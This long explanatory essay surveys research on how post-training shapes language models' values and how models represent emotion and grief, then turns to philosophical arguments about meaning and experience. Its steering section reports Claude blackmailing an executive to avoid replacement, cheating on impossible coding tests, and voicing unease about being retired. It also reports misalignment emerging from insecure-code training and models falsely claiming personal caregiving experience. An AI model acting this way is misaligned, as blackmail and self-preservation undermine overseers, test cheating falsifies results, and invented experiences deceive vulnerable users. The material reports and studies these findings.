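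The models might have been refusing the instruction, or they might have lost the link between each option and the view it expressed. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the option that expressed each view. Scores on this recognition task mostly fell along with scores for following instructions, which suggests that refusal was only a small part of the problem. In the fully trained Llama copies, both scores were close to zero. A little training on recognition questions raised both above 90%, while the copies largely kept their trained preference.

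The model recovered so quickly that it probably had not lost its knowledge of the opposing view. The scoring supports this. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both views to the right options, so random guessing would score about 25%, while a model that always picked the trained side would score zero. The copies had probably acquired a fixed habit of answering, which the recognition questions broke. The similar wording of the recognition questions and the instructions may also have helped the recovery.

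The formula for reward training shows how a slight majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the assistant. If every answer on one side scores at least Δ points more than every answer on the other, training multiplies that side's odds by at least exp(βΔ). With a difference of half a point and a β of 10, that is a factor of about 148, which would raise a side's share of answers from 50% to more than 99%.

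Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a target mix. In preliminary tests, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target while training still raised the reward on a different cultural dimension. Someone would still have to choose the target, the same difficulty critics raised about a "weighted average" of humanity's morals. These experiments also don't show how far commercial assistants have lost the ability to take other views, because the training of those assistants combines many aims, while these copies were trained on a single preference.

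In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models on sets of answers in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than its share of the training answers would predict. The shift was smaller on new questions. It was also smaller when the models reasoned before answering, and their agreement with each group then stayed close to its share.

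Later training could remove a preference, depending on the method. Further training on a balanced set of example answers brought the models back to an even split. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left most of the earlier preference in place even on balanced data. Adding balanced data at the end of training may therefore not produce a balanced model.

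Liu and colleagues also found that opinions can pass from one model to another. They had models with opposite leanings answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion on the survey topics, but the smaller models still came to lean the same way as the models whose answers they were trained on. This happened for every kind of question and every pair of groups. An assistant may therefore get an opinion from another company's assistant rather than from its own corpus or raters. The team did not score the base models before training them, so it is unclear how much of any leaning came from pretraining.

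### Knowing human values and acting on them

In these experiments, training changed what a model did by default without destroying what it could recognise. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much that distinction matters. Matthew Barnett addressed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for arguing that advanced AI is very dangerous.

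Much of the older debate used stories about wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with countless other things that nobody thinks to mention. Barnett uses the term "value identification" for the problem of specifying everything that matters well enough for a machine to pursue it safely. His argument has four steps:

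1. MIRI's researchers described two hard problems. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and the other was to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function favours.
2. GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its judgement openly when asked.
3. A later model of this kind could therefore serve as the function.
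4. So the first problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought, and they should now expect the whole task to be somewhat easier.

Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone. As he summarises their reply, MIRI's researchers say they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and in Soares's words "the hard bit is in making it care". MIRI's research agenda uses an analogy to show that understanding a purpose doesn't give anyone a motive to serve it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

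Barnett responds that understanding human values differs from specifying them. An AI might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or keep silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge as a function. He points out that in 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also argues that Bensinger's essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care describes a machine that pursues its given goal too exactly, regardless of what its makers meant. These texts support Barnett's first step. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

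The third step is weaker. A function that agrees with people about ordinary cases may still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, because the search will favour cases that the function wrongly rates as excellent. GPT-4o mini made this kind of error when it gave that rating to campaigning to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners. Reward models are working attempts at such a function, and their top-scoring answers vary with the language model they are built on. Barnett argues that human-level judgement is the right standard, since Yudkowsky's story requires only the judgements that the wisher would make. But an ordinary person's judgement has never had to withstand that kind of search either.

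A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but called his wording careless, and he restated it in terms of behaviour. Language models usually do what people mean, whereas the machines in the old stories followed instructions to the letter. This is a stronger point because it concerns what the systems do as well as what they know, but it is still about ordinary requests. GPT-5 condemned harmless taboo acts and then often helped with them, and training on a few thousand Dolly examples cut a model's score for compassion towards animals by about two fifths. Models seem to learn about human values easily from text, but whether they reliably act on that knowledge depends much more on later training.

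### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues offer an account of how later training produces such a disposition, which they call the persona selection model. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, both real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The values that a user meets are mainly the values of that character. Each training example, an answer y to a prompt x, is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. The idea resembles Bayes's rule for updating beliefs:

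P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be a careful adviser and 10% likely to be a malicious one. A careful adviser would give a certain piece of dangerous medical advice 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example containing that advice, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 85%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how training on bad medical advice could also change what the model tells Ruth about her brother.

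Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Later experiments changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. The wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the code in the training examples was essentially the same, because writing it no longer suggested malice. This is the strongest evidence for the account. If bad outputs simply strengthened a general tendency to behave badly, we would not expect changing the prompts to remove the misbehaviour.

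Models can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When a prompt told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This may be why documents about AI systems that resist temptation changed how models answered as assistants. Further evidence comes from models' internal representations, where some patterns are active when human characters in a text flatter someone or keep a secret. Adding those patterns to an assistant's representations makes it do the same.

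Emotional language is weaker evidence. Assistants sometimes refer to "our ancestors" or express distress at repeated abusive requests. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such expressions of emotion. But Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same idea, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, which may account for some of this language.

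Most of these results were already known when Marks and colleagues set out the account, so it has mostly been used to explain results rather than predict them. They are unsure how complete the account is, since the underlying model might have aims of its own and only play the Assistant. They also ask whether models will remain character-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. A commenter on their post considers this question especially important because reinforcement learning may come to use more computing power than pretraining.

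The persona account could explain why helpfulness training reduced compassion more than programming training did. A programming exercise reveals little about its author's attitude to horses, whereas a brisk answer about practical matters might suggest someone who gives horses no thought. Seawell and colleagues suggest instead that helpfulness and compassion compete for the same internal representations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a request for brief, purely practical advice to every helpfulness example. If the examples reduce compassion by suggesting an uncaring character, most of the compassion should remain, because a caring person would also answer briefly when asked to. If they reduce it by taking over shared representations, compassion should fall about as much as before.

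The transfer of political opinions between models is harder to explain with the persona account. In some of Liu and colleagues' training data, the teacher's answer was only the number of an option in a common-sense puzzle. Choosing option 2 reveals almost nothing about whether someone votes Democratic, yet the smaller models' opinions moved towards their teachers'. Training can evidently change a model's values even when readers couldn't infer a character from the answers.

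## What text conveys about emotion, the body and loss

An assistant that answers Ruth kindly will use words such as "guilt" and "loss", which it learned from people's writing and not from a tight throat or a sleepless night. If experience adds something that descriptions leave out, models and people should differ somewhere, and the simplest test is to compare how they treat single words.

### Rating words

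In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and one with 3,500. Seven of the rating scales measured general properties, such as how good or bad (valence) and how exciting or calming (arousal) the thing a word refers to is. Six measured how much people experience that thing through a particular sense, including interoception, the sensing of one's own body from inside. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

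The table gives the correlations between people's ratings and those of two of the models. The rows with an asterisk come from the study's earlier preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which covered only these two models.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Dominance (how much in control the word makes one feel) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
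| Vision* | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of foot or leg* | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the general scales* | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and movement scales* | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On valence, the two Google models in the later version, PaLM and Gemini, reached 0.78 and 0.87. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone conveys emotional meaning well, sensory meaning less well and bodily movement least well. One reason may be that people seldom write about movement. An account of a funeral may mention that the mourners wept, but it will rarely mention which muscles they used to kneel. Another reason may be that knowledge of movement depends more on having moved.

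GPT-4 agreed with people better on touch (0.76) than on arousal, so the division between emotion and the body is not as clear as this suggests. Part of the reason is that people don't agree much about arousal either. Ratings in two human collections correlated at only 0.62. But the models' agreement on arousal also varied with the collection used. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the second one, GPT-4's correlation with people fell to 0.43 and Gemini's fell from 0.66 to 0.15. The evidence for close agreement on emotion is strong mainly for valence.

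Xu and colleagues allowed for human disagreement by checking whether a single run of a model resembled a single person as closely as two people resembled each other. It did in 16 of 28 combinations of model and scale for the general scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement matches. One of its four sensory matches was for interoception, the sense most relevant to grief, on which the other three models did badly. This is a modest result, because the benchmark for the senses rests on only 105 pairs of people, but it shows that a system without a body can learn which words people connect with internal sensations.

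GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest to vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helps. But the two models also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and Gemini, also trained on images, did not match people on interoception. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can close some of the gap.

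When the researchers asked how far the models experienced each word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far *human beings* experience it instead. The ratings therefore show only what a model has learned about people, and they show even that coarsely. "Grief" and "nausea" are both very unpleasant words, so a model could rate both correctly without knowing how they differ.

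### Saying what a word brings to mind

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models mention when no aspect is specified. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They took the instructions and the four answer categories from an earlier experiment with people, and another model sorted the answers into those categories. In an invented example, for the noun "promise", "a handshake" would count as bodily, "guilt" as an inner state, "my family" as social and "oath" as a verbal association.

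The models listed far fewer feelings and other inner states than people did, and far more verbal associations. They mentioned bodily and social properties about as often as people did, but for different words. For example, a model might list a handshake for "agreement", while people listed it for "trust".

Chlapanis and colleagues measured how closely a model's pattern across the nouns matched people's in each category. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. A second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models did not do reliably better.

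The human figures are a demanding standard because they come from comparing one group's average with another's. A group contains people with different lives, whereas ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. Language also differed in the first experiment, where the people answered in German and the models in English. These differences don't explain why models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, which suggests a shared tendency and not just noise.

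The models did much better when the researchers named the aspects that mattered. On a task with 751 nouns and 14 scales, including emotion, morality and social content, the strongest model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with a human figure of about 0.89. Here, larger models did perform better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma models have internal features connected with bodily and social content, and that strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the matching kind. So the models had information that could affect their output, but a plain request for associations didn't bring it out as it does in people. The results do not show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible for this difference. An assistant trained to give clear definitions might answer "bereavement" with "mourning" even if its base model would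 have answered "empty chair".

### Emotion patterns inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the averaging method others have used to find moral directions. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate", Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. In each story, a character felt the given emotion. To get the pattern for an emotion, the researchers averaged the model's representations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They left out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear, and removed directions along which emotionally neutral text also varied a lot.

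The patterns respond to situations as well as to emotion words. When a user writes that their dog died that morning after fourteen years and asks what to do with his things, the "sad" pattern is active although the user names no feeling. A model could do this by associating death with sadness. In a stricter test, someone writes that they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and want more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 strengthens the "terrified" pattern in Claude's later layers. Only one digit has changed and the writer is still cheerful, so the pattern must reflect the danger of the dose.

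The arrangement of the patterns resembles the one psychologists have found for human emotions. Fear lies near anxiety, sadness lies near grief, and joy and sadness point in opposite directions. The line along which the patterns vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant and accounts for 26% of their variation. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, positions on this line correlate at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. A second line, which accounts for 15% of the variation, correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Anthropic's researchers do not find the resemblance surprising, because a much simpler program might recover a similar arrangement from the stories or even from the emotion words alone. The arrangement confirms that the patterns are about emotion, but it provides little evidence of how Claude uses them.

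Claude represents the user's emotions separately from the emotional tone of its own reply. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, as when someone casually dismisses weeks of chest pain. The emotion patterns at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The patterns just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well, and in all eight cases the "loving" pattern grew stronger at that point, whatever the user's mood. This resembles cognitive empathy followed by a caring response, rather than the simplest kind of affective empathy, in which one person starts to feel another's distress.

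### What changes when researchers add an emotion

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails showing that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" by the same amount lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't come simply from making the model's state more negative.

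In another experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass impossible tests. It cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Some of the cheating runs contained no visible sign of desperation. An emotion pattern can therefore influence what a model does without affecting how emotional it sounds, so calm prose is weak evidence that no such pattern is active.

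The "loving" pattern can also lead Claude to endorse false beliefs. One user believed that a late grandfather was communicating by making the lights flicker. Claude replied that the user was finding comfort in a pattern that felt meaningful. The "loving" pattern was strong while Claude consoled the user and weaker when it mentioned how readily brains find patterns. The researchers did not steer that conversation, but in similar ones, steering towards "loving" made Claude more likely to endorse a false belief. Steered this way, it told someone who was frightened of painting disasters that the ability to foresee them was a gift. Steering away from "loving" made its replies harsher. A friend of the bereaved user would also have to choose between comfort and candour, and to weigh what the belief was doing for the user. The steering results show only that the "loving" pattern affects how Claude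 balances the two.

The researchers call the effects "functional emotions", meaning expression and behaviour modelled on those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not infer that Claude feels anything. Human emotion includes a concept, outward behaviour, brain activity, bodily changes and an experience, and their experiments concern only the concept and its effects on behaviour. The same patterns also become active for any character in a text, including the user and people in stories. A "sad" pattern can be active because Claude is reading a sad novel, so its activity alone does not show that Claude is sad.

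The patterns are also brief, reflecting whichever emotion matters for the next few words rather than staying active for as long as a character is supposed to be feeling it. Grief, by contrast, can last for years and affect days on which nobody mentions the dead. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which speakers hid or did not express what they felt. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it. Claude may instead look back at earlier text to recover a character's feelings when it needs them, which would be enough to write a widow consistently but is not obviously similar to grieving.

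These patterns seem to come mostly from pretraining. The researchers measured them in the base model just before it replied to prompts, and the results correlated with those for the finished assistant at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. It also changed what the model said about itself. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the base model said it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished assistant said it found something unsettling in the prospect. An assistant's melancholy remarks are therefore poor evidence that it is melancholy, because further training can make them more or less common.

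### Guessing the writer's own word

A model had to predict the last word of the invented story about Ruth, which ended "she smiled and felt ashamed". In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) set models a similar task with real accounts. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people said how they felt, then hid the emotion words. The posts averaged 259 words and together contained 251 different words for emotions. The correct answer was the word the writer had chosen, whereas most earlier collections used labels added by other people.

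Without examples to learn from, the best of the 14 models guessed the exact word 31.8% of the time. That model was RoBERTa, which has just 125 million parameters and was trained only to fill in hidden words, so doing well at this task evidently doesn't require the wider abilities of a large assistant. GPT-4o scored 31.3%, which rose to 36.4% when it was given four examples from similar posts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models worse.

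Exact matching counts "furious" and "angry" as different answers, so Shu and colleagues also compared words by their links with eight basic emotions, such as fear and trust, and with positive or negative feeling. GPT-4o's word had the same set of links as the writer's in 38.8% of cases, or 43.6% when it was given examples. GPT-4o and two other strong models tended to put "afraid" where the writer had put "terrified", and "grateful" where the writer had put "thankful". They also overused words a counsellor might choose, such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while people more often wrote that they were happy, scared, sad or tired.

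These scores would be easier to interpret if other people had tried to guess the same words, because a stranger might also fail to tell from a post whether its writer felt "irritated" or "annoyed". The researchers asked three experts on emotion to compare GPT-4o's word with the writer's, without knowing which was which, in 213 posts where the two words expressed different basic emotions. The majority chose the model's word in 97 posts, chose the writer's in 89, and found both equally suitable in 5. In the other 22, all three experts disagreed. They were unanimous on only 36.2% of the posts.

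The experts tended to choose the model's word when it was more specific or better fitted the definition of an emotion, and the writer's word when it fitted the rest of the post. Their choices show that GPT-4o's guesses are plausible, but not that they are right, because the other word came from the person who had the feeling. Writers can also misname their feelings, or settle for "tired" because "hopeless" would alarm their friends. If a model replaces "tired" with a term that better fits a textbook definition, it may remove the reticence that a friend would notice.

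GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may guess better. They may also have been trained on the posts, all of which were public by April 2024.

### Replies to families living with dementia

Comforting someone takes more than naming the feeling. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares how carers and language models reply to people who look after a relative with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. The posts were requests for help on a Reddit forum and on ALZConnected, a site run by the Alzheimer's Association, where other carers had replied. The researchers gave the same posts to three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 1.5 4B, and told them to answer as a peer would. They then used software to count the words in both sets of replies by category. The table gives each category's share of all words, averaged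 over the replies.

| Category | Carers' replies | Models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| "You", "your" | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Focus on the past | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Anxiety | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Sadness | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Death | 0.10% | 0.04% |

The models used twice as many words for sadness as the carers did, but less than half as many words about death. They wrote about the reader's feelings, while the carers wrote more about their own experiences. Models neglected emotion in *The Grounding Gap*, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks differ. A model that lists verbal associations for an abstract noun may still fill a reply with words about feelings when someone is upset and its instructions ask for support. In both tasks, models differ from people in what they choose to mention.

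Goel and colleagues read 1,000 of the carers' replies and sorted the personal stories in them into seven types. The most common type, found in 25.7% of the replies, was about dealing with doctors, care homes and insurance. Stories of grief and emotional survival came next, at 19.3%. In one, which the researchers paraphrase to protect the writer, a child had begun to mourn the person their mother used to be while she was still physically present. Other carers described what they had tried, admitted to guilt about moving a parent into care, or warned of dangers. One family's mother found another way to use the stove after they had turned it off and thought that would be enough.

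The researchers also read 637 of the models' replies, which were strongest when reassuring carers that their guilt was understandable and that they were doing their best. The practical advice was general, such as seeing a social worker who specialises in care for older people. Replies about grief named the feeling but did not describe how anyone had lived through it. One from Llama, for instance, called it heartbreaking to watch a parent lose her independence.

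Text can convey the details that the models lacked, since the forums are text and often mention stoves and pill boxes. A stronger model, or one with different instructions, could probably write a convincing story about its mother and the stove, but the story would be a lie. A carer's story supports the advice because it really happened, and the reader can ask what the family did next.

Some replies did claim such a history. Llama wrote "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too". In other replies, a model said that many caregivers had shared things with it. GPT-4o mini mostly avoided personal claims and wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings", and MedGemma's replies were even more reserved. Goel and colleagues do not report how often the false claims occurred. The models were told to answer as a peer, which encouraged such claims.

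Next-token prediction explains why a model would produce these sentences. Replies on a carers' forum often begin with "I've been there too", and it is usually true. Training therefore rewards a model for predicting the sentence in that position. Llama learned to console people this way from text by people whose parents had dementia, but it lacks the shared experience that makes the words consoling. The difference between the three models suggests that developers can discourage such claims. Goel and colleagues recommend that an assistant help carers find real stories, with the consent of the people who told them, and refer carers who need shared experience to other people.

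### How readers value an AI's sympathy

Goel and colleagues did not ask carers what they thought of the replies. They cite earlier research in which people found AI-written sympathy convincing until they learned where it came from. Such a rating measures a reply's effect on the reader, so it can be high even if no one cared about the reader, just as a condolence card can comfort someone who doesn't know that a secretary chose it.

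If readers value the same words less once they learn that a model wrote them, the drop must come from what they believe about the source. One explanation is that readers may value sympathy partly as a sign that another person has given them time or has suffered something similar, and a model's reply is not such a sign. Another is that they may think less of anything a machine writes. Researchers could separate these explanations by having readers rate both sympathy and practical advice, with each labeled as written by a person or by a model. A general prejudice against machines should lower both ratings about equally, while a wish for another person's concern should lower the rating of sympathy more.

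Knowing that a reply comes from an AI can also help. Goel and colleagues report that carers value AI partly because it doesn't judge them or expect anything in return. A daughter who resents her father's illness may find it easier to admit this to a program than to her brother. Putting the feeling into words can give her some relief, even if she doubts that the reply expresses any concern.

People's first reactions to a chatbot may not last, however. The caregiver study cites research on chatbots that seek a relationship with the user by simulating emotion and claiming experiences. People enjoyed these chatbots less over time, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek an AI's company in future. A single rating made soon after reading one kind reply would not show either change.

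## Whether grief can be known without grieving

Suppose a woman named Nora has read every published memoir of bereavement, but nobody close to her has ever died. A language model has read many of the same books. Such reading might give either of them three things:

- facts about grief, for example that it often includes anger and guilt as well as sadness
- the ability to predict and describe grief, for example by continuing a widow's diary convincingly
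- knowledge of what it is like to grieve

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know what grief is like without going through it. Some critics of language models deny that a model trained only on text can know even the facts about grief, because they think its words aren't about anything.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning connects form to something outside language, and they write it as a relation:

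M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to get across. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent is a wish about an actual window, and understanding the sentence means working out that intent from the words. A corpus contains expressions but none of the intents, so they conclude that no amount of text is enough to learn the relation.

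They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

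The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, and the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

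When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give usable advice. Bender and Koller had considered the objection that enough text might make up for the lack of meaning, and answered that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model that can recombine what it has read doesn't need a stored reply for every message. Their argument was a poor forecast of what models would be able to do, but their claim about meaning doesn't depend on it, since an octopus that gave perfect advice would still never have come across a bear.

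The octopus could console A more easily than it could save her. If she wrote that her sister had died, it could send whatever B usually said in response to bad news, and Bender and Koller accept that it can manage messages whose purpose is mainly social. Their octopus is also lonely, a feeling that a model may not have, but it doesn't know that A's word "lonely" refers to that feeling. Nora, by contrast, uses the word "grief" correctly but has never felt grief. The octopus argument is about the connection between words and things, so it doesn't show whether a model has any feelings that its words could refer to.

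The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that it follows from some standard definitions but not others. On Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program that built a detailed model of the world from text and used it to interpret every sentence would still be working without meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) asks whether a model's sentences have meaning of their own or only the meaning readers give them. In either case, a reader could learn true things about grief from those sentences.

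Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely on form. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from examples in which people labeled how one sentence relates to another. Their argument therefore applies to a text-only base model, but much less clearly to an assistant that has also learned from images and human ratings.

### Structure in words and structure in the world

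One reply to the octopus argument is that the relations among words mirror the relations among things, so a system that learns how words are related also learns about how things are related. Williams (2025) reviews the evidence in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Abdou and colleagues compared the representations of colour words in BERT and two similar models to a standard set of coordinates for how colours look to people. Words for similar colours had similar representations, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found that some models place historical events roughly in date order along a direction in their representations.

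*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the representations of a language model and those of a separate vision model line up after a simple linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. In another example, Bender and Koller argue that a system with a lot of English text and a lot of photographs, but nothing to connect them, could not answer a question about what is cute in a picture. If words and pictures form the same pattern, however, such a system might be able to match them. But if researchers need some matched words and pictures to find the transformation, they are supplying the missing connection.

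Williams thinks a match between two patterns is not enough for one to represent the other, because such matches are easy to find. With some ingenuity, someone could pair a model's emotion words with towns so that similar emotions went with neighbouring towns, but the model would still not represent the towns. He therefore also requires the system to use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active in one place, and the cells for adjacent places are strongly connected. On several theories of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this network like a map to find the shortest way to a goal, and it arrives because the network matches the layout of the ground.

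A text-only model's task is to produce text, so its representations may match the world only because they match language, and language matches the world. Williams nevertheless takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world itself. The steering experiments on Claude provide part of the evidence he asks for. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat more often, which shows that the model uses the pattern, but not whether the pattern represents desperation or the way people write about it.

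If Williams's condition is met for grief, the model would represent grief as close to sadness, far from joy, and something that follows a death and fades unevenly. Having these facts about grief would answer the octopus argument, but it would not amount to knowing what grief is like. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, but even knowing every such relation would not tell her what orange looks like.

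### Grounding that writers have already done

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the problem of connecting words to the world without solving it. They compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult written sources and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. For a person in situation h, they call the model's answer sound when

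P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of claims the person draws from the model's answer. P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Suppose Ruth asks whether it is normal to feel relief after a parent's long illness. If the model answers that many people feel it, the claim belongs to both sets. If the model adds that the relief always passes within a month, that claim belongs only to the first set because reliable sources don't support it, and Floridi and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

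People also have direct experience of the world, while a language model relies on writers who had that experience. A widow who wrote that her anger surprised her knew which feeling she meant, and a model can pass on what she wrote without having connected the word "anger" to the feeling.

This is a good account of how a model could state facts about grief. But it separates models from people less sharply than Floridi and colleagues suggest, because Nora also relies on the widow whenever she writes about grief. Most people who talk about black holes rely on astronomers in the same way. Nora differs from the model in that she has connected many other words, including "anger", to the world for herself.

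The account also deals only with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. If knowing what grief is like is not knowledge of a proposition, a model could meet the soundness condition every time and still lack that knowledge.

### Mary and the memoirs

The best-known argument about such knowledge comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. As The New Atlantis recounts it, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black, white and grey room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a monitor without ever seeing a colour. Then she leaves the room. Jackson's argument has three steps:

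1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing colour.
2. When she first sees colour, she learns something new.
3. So some facts about seeing colour are not physical facts.

Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. Someone can reject the third step and still accept the second, which is what matters for grief. If Mary learns something from seeing red, then Nora would presumably learn something from losing her father. The argument assumes that Mary has the facts, so it gives no reason to doubt that Nora has them.

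Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis reply that Mary gains an ability but no new information. For Nemirow, understanding what it is like to see red means being able to visualise red at will. Lewis lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. He compares this to knowing a locomotive by sight, which a person can do without being able to write down its geometry, and may fail to do even after learning the geometry.

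On this view, Nora lacks certain skills. She can't remember grieving. If her father died, she might not recognise her first numb week as grief, though the memoirs would help. It is less clear whether she can imagine grief. People improve at imagining things with practice, and a novelist who had never lost anyone might become good at imagining grief. If knowing what grief is like consists of such skills, Nora could have some of them or have them to a degree. But continuing a widow's diary is a different skill. Nora might do it by imagining the widow's feelings or by remembering how widows write.

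Paul Churchland replies that Mary becomes acquainted with something she already knew by description, so only her way of knowing it changes. Similarly, Nora knows about the same state as the widow, but only by description, and more memoirs would just add to that description. This makes the gap look harder to cross than it does on the ability reply. However, grief is much more complex than a colour, and Nora is already acquainted with some of its parts, including sadness, anger, guilt and longing.

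Martine Nida-Rümelin, who defends Jackson's argument, changed the story to separate having an experience from knowing what other people call it. Before Mary leaves the room, someone brings her blocks painted in random colours. She sees red but may think it is the colour people call "blue". She finds out which colour is blue only when she goes outside and sees the sky. The lonely octopus is in a similar position, as is a child who feels terrible after a death and has no word for it. Memoirs are useful here because mourners can learn from them that other people have felt the same and what they call it.

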